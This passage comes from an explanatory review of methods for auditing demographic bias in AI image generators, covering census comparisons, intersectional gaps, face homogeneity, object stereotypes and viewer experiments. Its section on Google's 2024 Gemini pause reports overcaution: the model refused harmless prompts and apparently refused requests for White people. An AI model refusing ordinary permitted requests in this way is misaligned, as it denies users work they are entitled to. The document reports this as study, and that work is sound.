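| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are effectively tied in their average distance from the census. The published 95% intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but the distance varies so much between prompts that a different set of 150 prompts could easily move either average by 0.02. Stable Diffusion's model is much further from the census than the choice of prompts could explain.

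The distance doesn't show which groups are missing. All three generators underrepresented Black people, Imagen 4 Fast most of all. Only 172 of its 15,000 portraits (1.1%) were labeled Black, even though the team had deliberately included places and surnames with large Black populations. Its share of Black portraits was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and for "a person from Baltimore" it drew far too many White people.

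Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, by contrast, generated fewer White people than expected from the census, and more Asian people than expected in roles such as chief executive and actor. Mucher and colleagues note that Asian people would be much more common if the reference were global, so this model, which matched the census worst, might match the world population better. The model also produced the widest range of skin tones.

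All three generators did well with surnames strongly linked to one national origin, and the distances for Schmidt, Chen and Kim were below 0.1. The generators did worse with a name such as Charles, which is common among Black Americans but has no such obvious link.

The choice of prompts, such as "a person from Memphis", applies an idea from US discrimination law. Courts often lack direct proof that someone meant to discriminate, so they accept evidence based on neutral-looking details that tend to go with race. An employer's treatment of people with ethnic names can be evidence of discrimination by national origin, and a lender's refusals in certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of discrimination by race. In voting cases, courts examine oddly shaped districts that separate mostly minority neighbourhoods from the rest.

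Mucher and colleagues also cite court rulings to support auditing a generator without setting targets for it. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". But a court declined to block a Texas rule requiring online platforms to disclose how they use algorithms. Mucher and colleagues compare an audit to this disclosure. Another court objected to a California rule requiring companies to judge whether their own content might harm children.

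The analogy to housing cases is limited because those cases involved real people who lost a home or a loan, and nobody applies to appear in a generated picture. The precedents therefore support this way of gathering evidence better than they support a claim that a company broke the law. The prompts also don't avoid racial classification altogether, since Gemini still assigns a race to every portrait, and its Hispanic labels are unreliable. Mucher and colleagues call audits for public purchasing only "arguably" permissible and acknowledge that other countries would need their own prompts and statistics.

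### When the reference figures mislead

A single job title can cover very different occupations. Gupta and Brown compared generated cleaners with a workforce that is 46% female, an average of two US categories. Women are 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Between 8% and 20% of the generated cleaners were women. The shortfall is 9 to 21 percentage points if the pictures show janitors, and 69 to 81 points if they show housekeepers.

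Gupta and Brown point out that the direction is the same either way. But their list of historically female jobs includes cleaners, and by their own figure women aren't a majority of cleaners. Without cleaners, the share of men in those jobs would fall from 57.6% to 54% or 55%, even before any correction for labelling errors.

The date of the figures matters too. Hammad and Sowah compared generated astronauts with NASA's, of whom 61 of 360, or 16.9%, have been women. That total covers the agency's whole history, including the years when every astronaut was a man. Emu's 29% women is too high by this standard but could be too low compared with the astronauts NASA employs today.

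Racial categories are even harder to match because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes, Hispanic people in US statistics "may be of any race." In the bureau's *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*, the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic totals for 2025 add up to 116% of all workers. White workers make up 75.5%, but that includes White Hispanic workers. If every Hispanic worker were also White, non-Hispanic White workers would make up 55.6% of all workers.

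If a classifier gives each face only one label and Latino is one of the options, its count of White faces should be compared with a figure between those two. DeepFace labelled as White 59.1% of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures, which is 16 points below the higher figure and 3.5 points above the lower one. DeepFace also has a Middle Eastern label, while US employment statistics have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White. Adding the faces that DeepFace labelled Middle Eastern (8.9%) and Latino (6.0%) brings the White share to 74.0%, close to the official 75.5%. The apparent shortage of White people could therefore come entirely from the difference in categories.

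### When a prompt has only one right answer

In February 2024, Google had to pause a three-week-old feature of its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people, because it had applied a varied mix of people too widely. Users had obtained pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for White people. Morris (2024) reported the pause on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

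The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes him as explaining that efforts to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to exclude any group.

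A varied mix of apparent genders and races is a sensible target for the prompt "a doctor", which leaves both open, but less so for "a Nazi soldier", which largely implies both.

OpenAI runs a separate test for such cases, with prompts such as "the founding fathers". It wants no variation in these images, though it does want variation for "a doctor". The people had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so we can't calculate a margin of error for the difference. A model that drew only White men would get a perfect score for the founding fathers, so the result means little without a count for open prompts. Another of OpenAI's examples, "a stereotypical Indian person", is a strange choice for a test with one right answer, given how varied India's population is.

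A system can treat prompts differently by rewriting them before they reach the image model. Hammad and Sowah found that OpenAI's system turned "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman. When they asked it not to change the prompt, it described a Middle Eastern man in his forties. This is direct evidence that DALL-E 3's rewriting step can add gender and race, which makes rewriting a more likely cause of the conflicting counts for that model.

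A rewriter still has to identify which prompts are open, and many are only partly open. In 1985 the US Supreme Court had eight men and one woman, so a generator asked for "a Supreme Court justice in 1985" should draw a woman one time in nine. It would be wrong to draw women never or half the time. An auditor would have to look up the court's membership to know the right share.

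## What can a balanced count hide?

A generator can match its reference distribution exactly and still portray the groups very differently. Suppose an auditor gives two generators the prompt "two hospital workers" and makes 50 pictures with each. Each set then contains 100 people, all of them Black or White:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Black people | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
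| Black women | 25 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Pictures with both a woman and a man | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Women treating a patient | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Men treating a patient | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Different faces among the Black people | 50 | 5 |

Generator B produces only two scenes, one with two Black men treating a patient and one with two White women filling in forms, and it repeats the same few faces. Both generators get a perfect score for gender and for race when measured against equal shares.

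*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* reports 201 men and 198 women in 400 pictures of hospital executives made with Google's Imagen. But these totals combine four roles, including chief nurse. If a quarter of the pictures showed chief nurses and all of those were women, women would be only about a third of the other executives.

*Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* distinguishes representational bias (who appears in the pictures) from presentation bias (how the pictures portray them). Separate counts of gender and race can't measure presentation bias, and they can also miss some gaps in who appears.

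### Missing combinations

If half the people in a set are women and half are Black, Black women can make up anything from none of the set to half of it. Wei and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in the 1,000 faces that each of eight generators produced for a neutral prompt. Four generators produced no Black women under 40. In the other four, Black women under 40 made up between 0.6% and 6.4% of the faces, and the average over all eight was 1.3%.

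The team compares this with 5.27%, the share of the world's population that would be Black women under 40 if age, gender and race were independent (62.7% under 40 × 49.7% female × 16.9% Black). However, the four generators that produced no young Black women produced hardly any Black people, 0.9% at most, so an ordinary count by race would have shown the problem.

To find what an ordinary count misses, we can multiply each generator's own shares. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's faces were 97.4% young, 17.2% female and 13.9% Black, so about 2.3% should have been young Black women. These are the figures per 1,000 faces for the four generators that drew any:

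| Generator | Black people | Young Black women, expected | Young Black women, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 88 | 25 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 139 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen-Image | 201 | 21 | 17 |
| Wan2.1 | 200 | 93 | 64 |

Chance could explain the small gaps for FLUX Schnell and Qwen-Image, but not the gaps for Wan2.1 and Stable Diffusion. Wei and colleagues identify Wan2.1 as the only generator above the world figure, yet it produced about 29 fewer young Black women than expected from its own shares. Labelling errors probably don't explain Stable Diffusion's gap, because FairFace would have had to mislabel about three quarters of the young Black women it generated.

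Adding three age bands to two genders and four racial groups makes 24 combinations. On average, 16.5 of them had fewer than ten faces in 1,000. Seven of the eight rarest combinations were groups of people aged 60 or over.

Finding such gaps takes far more than 100 pictures per job, because a group that makes up 1% of a generator's output will be absent from a set of 100 pictures 37% of the time.

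### Balanced sets of uniform pictures

Sambandham and Schön showed that trying to balance the total can make the people in each picture more alike. They used two generators to make pictures of two to four people, covering 30 jobs, first without and then with Embedding Arithmetic, their earlier method for reducing bias. The method shifts the numerical form of the prompt towards a chosen demographic group. The shift applies to the whole scene, so it pushes all the nurses in a picture towards the same group. The next picture may be shifted towards a different group, so the total comes out nearly even.

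They measured the skew of the whole set by taking the race whose share was furthest from 25% and dividing that gap by the largest gap possible. For diversity within each picture, they used the entropy of eight groups (four races, each split by gender), scaled to the number of people so that it is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group and 1 if everyone belongs to a different one. These are the averages, from 4,500 pictures for each method and generator:

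| Method | FLUX.1-Dev, race skew | FLUX.1-Dev, diversity within pictures | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, race skew | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, diversity within pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.748 | 0.524 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| One shift for the whole scene | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.069 | 0.319 |
| A separate shift for each person | 0.299 | 0.794 | 0.306 | 0.832 |

A skew of 0.748 means one race made up 81% of the faces, and 0.079 means every race was within six percentage points of 25%. By the usual count, then, the whole-scene correction is very successful. But in a set of two-person pictures, a diversity of 0.285 would mean only 28.5% of the pictures showed people from different groups, compared with 87.5% if the generator drew each person at random from eight equally common groups.

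The last row is the pair's new method, which locates each person while the picture is still forming and steers them separately. It assigns the groups at random, which almost guarantees a high score for diversity within pictures. But when 65 volunteers compared pictures side by side, they also rated the new method's pictures as more diverse than those with a single shift 90.5% of the time.

A picture in which everyone looks alike isn't always at fault, since three brothers, for example, should look alike. Diversity within a picture, like a total count, has to be judged against a reference, and equal shares of eight groups is a demanding one. An and Kwak had a similar difficulty judging which pairs of models advertisers put together.

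A balanced count can also hide stereotypes about roles. If every picture of a boss and an assistant shows a man as the boss and a woman as the assistant, half the people shown are women. Sambandham and Schön describe a test by Wan and Chang in which DALL-E 3 drew two people with contrasting social roles. More than 74% of the pictures matched stereotypes about gender and work, whereas half would match if each picture had one woman and one man in random roles. The same model could avoid these stereotypes when drawing one person.

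Prompting for groups instead of single people can make the totals more even without changing who appears most often. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a study of pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff, found less skew in group pictures than in single portraits, but young, light-skinned men were still the most common.

### Faces that look alike

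A set of images can include every group in the right proportion but show one group's members as near copies of each other. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki noticed this in SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern people in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). In a small sample, all the men had beards and brown skin, and all the women seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

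To measure the pattern, they generated 1,000 pictures for each of six races and turned every face into an embedding. They then calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the others of the same race, where a higher number means the faces are more alike. White faces were the most varied, while Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61.

The face-recognition software could be partly responsible, because it may be better at telling White faces apart. But when the team trained SDXL further on varied photographs from Flickr, the same software gave Middle Eastern faces an average similarity of only 0.41, so much of the original sameness must have come from SDXL.

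Mucher and colleagues use a related measure, the homogeneity gap:

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

If pairs of Black faces have an average similarity of 0.40, and pairs of one Black face and one face from another group have an average of 0.30, the gap is 0.10. Some gap is normal because people of the same apparent race share features, so the useful comparison is between one group's gap and another's.

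In Flux Schnell's portraits, Black faces had a gap of 0.110, although its faces were otherwise the most varied of the three generators tested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had a gap of 0.107 for White faces and 0.065 for Asian faces, so the sameness doesn't always affect minorities most. That generator also had the widest range of skin tones but the highest overall similarity between faces. Its portraits for "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" included two with a similarity of 0.838.

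Surnames give the clearest example of a good count hiding faces that look alike. Imagen 4 Fast's portraits for the surname Kim closely matched the census by race, but their homogeneity gap was 0.237. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a prompt that produces almost only Asian faces will give a more uniform set than one that produces a mixture. A fairer test would compare the portraits with photographs of real people called Kim.

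Imagen 4 Fast's darkest-skinned faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next darkest range. This is the team's most striking result, but also its least certain, because only 40 of the 15,000 portraits were in the darkest range.

### Main characters, bystanders and objects

In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) asked ChatGPT to write 80 short scenes about judges, pastors, poets and rappers without mentioning anyone's gender or race, and DALL-E 3 illustrated them. At least 60 of the 80 pictures had a woman in the background, but only four had a woman as the main character. All 40 judges and pastors were White men.

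Counting every face equally would miss most of this. The study is small, though, and Ferreira coded all the pictures alone. ChatGPT also received the scenes in batches of ten, so pictures from the same batch may have influenced one another.

A face count misses pictures that contain no people. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues used three models to generate 2,700 pictures of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears, with 20 pictures per prompt from each model. Some prompts named only the object, while others added a group, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". GPT-4o labelled details such as colour and shape, and a human checker agreed with 95.4% of a sample of those labels.

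All 20 cars that Imagen 4 made for women were red, and all those it made for men were charcoal grey. Every teddy bear that OpenAI's GPT Image-1 made for Black people was chocolate brown, and every cup it made for the elderly was a sippy cup. Altogether, the team found 193 cases in which some detail was the same in all 20 pictures.

These prompts name a group, so the study measures what a model associates with women or the elderly, not whom it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a group. To investigate this too, Choi and colleagues compared the objects for each group with those from the plain prompt, using a score on which 0 means no difference. Objects for middle-aged people were closest to the plain ones (0.235), and those for the elderly were furthest (0.328). The team concludes that the models assume a middle-aged, White customer. The evidence for "White" is thin, because the scores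 for White, Asian and Black people were close (0.261, 0.268 and 0.278).

### Experiments on viewers

These differences matter more if they affect what viewers believe. AlDahoul and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each comparing two groups of people whose pictures would have the same count by gender and race. In one, people saw six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men and then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Some people saw six men with beards, and others saw men with varying amounts of facial hair. The other experiment did the same with Middle Eastern women and head coverings.

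A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures. People who saw the uniform pictures gave higher estimates than this group, and people who saw the varied ones gave lower estimates. Telling viewers that an artist, rather than an AI, had made the pictures made no significant difference.

The researchers call the lower estimates less biased but don't compare them with the real percentages, so the experiments show that beliefs changed but not whether they became more accurate. The researchers present the results in a graph and don't state the average changes in the text.

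Two similar experiments varied the mix of people in the pictures. After seeing six men in a job such as accountant, people gave higher estimates of the percentage of men in that job, and after seeing three men and three women, they gave lower ones. A racially mixed set lowered estimates of how many people in a job are White, but an all-White set had no significant effect. In the earlier experiment with bank advertisements, balanced pictures also had a clearer effect than one-sided ones.

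Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reported how much seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers changed people's judgments of who looked like one. In their experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set of six had one White, one Asian and one Black man, and one woman of each race. One group then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of them White men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group saw abstract patterns. Then everyone repeated the task.

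| Group | Chose the White man before | Chose the White man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by about seven percentage points (95% range: 1 to 13). The effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.46, which researchers usually call small to medium. A follow-up experiment gave similar results. The main experiment doesn't show whether balance would have prevented the change, because nobody in it saw a balanced set of managers. People did the task soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

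Generated pictures usually reach an audience only after someone has chosen them. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments on that choice with 2,994 American adults. People chose fewer stereotyped pictures when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped, partly because there were fewer to choose from. Knowing about the problem did not by itself stop people from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

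### Extra measures that software can add

The best argument for a simple count is that it takes little work and catches the worst failures. Wei and colleagues needed only the race labels to see that four of the generators they tested drew almost no Black people. A generator that fails such a count has a problem regardless of what else an auditor might measure, but passing does not prove that it portrays the groups alike.

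Software can do much of the further checking:

| What to measure | What the software needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | The labels from the original count | Rare groups need many more pictures |
| Diversity within a picture | The same labels, grouped by picture | Someone has to decide how mixed a picture should be |
| Sameness within a group | Face embeddings | The software may tell some groups' faces apart better than others' |
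| Objects, clothing and settings | A model that describes pictures | People have to check a sample of the descriptions |

The first two take almost no extra work, but combining labels compounds their errors. If a classifier gets gender right for 88% of Black women and race right for 90%, and the errors are independent, it gets both right for about 79%.

An auditor can use an existing image-labelling service to identify clothing and settings. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* used Google Vision for this and also counted race, sex and age in DALL-E's pictures.

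Identifying people's roles in a picture is harder to automate than counting faces. Software that treated the largest face as the main character would fail on a picture of a judge at the far end of a courtroom. A model that answers questions about pictures might do better, if people first checked its answers against their own.

Looking at the pictures can also reveal what a count misses. Choi and colleagues' software recorded whether an object had text on it, but the team went through all 2,700 pictures by eye to see what was there. GPT Image-1 had put Korean and Taiwanese flags on the screens of laptops for Asian people, and the words "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people.
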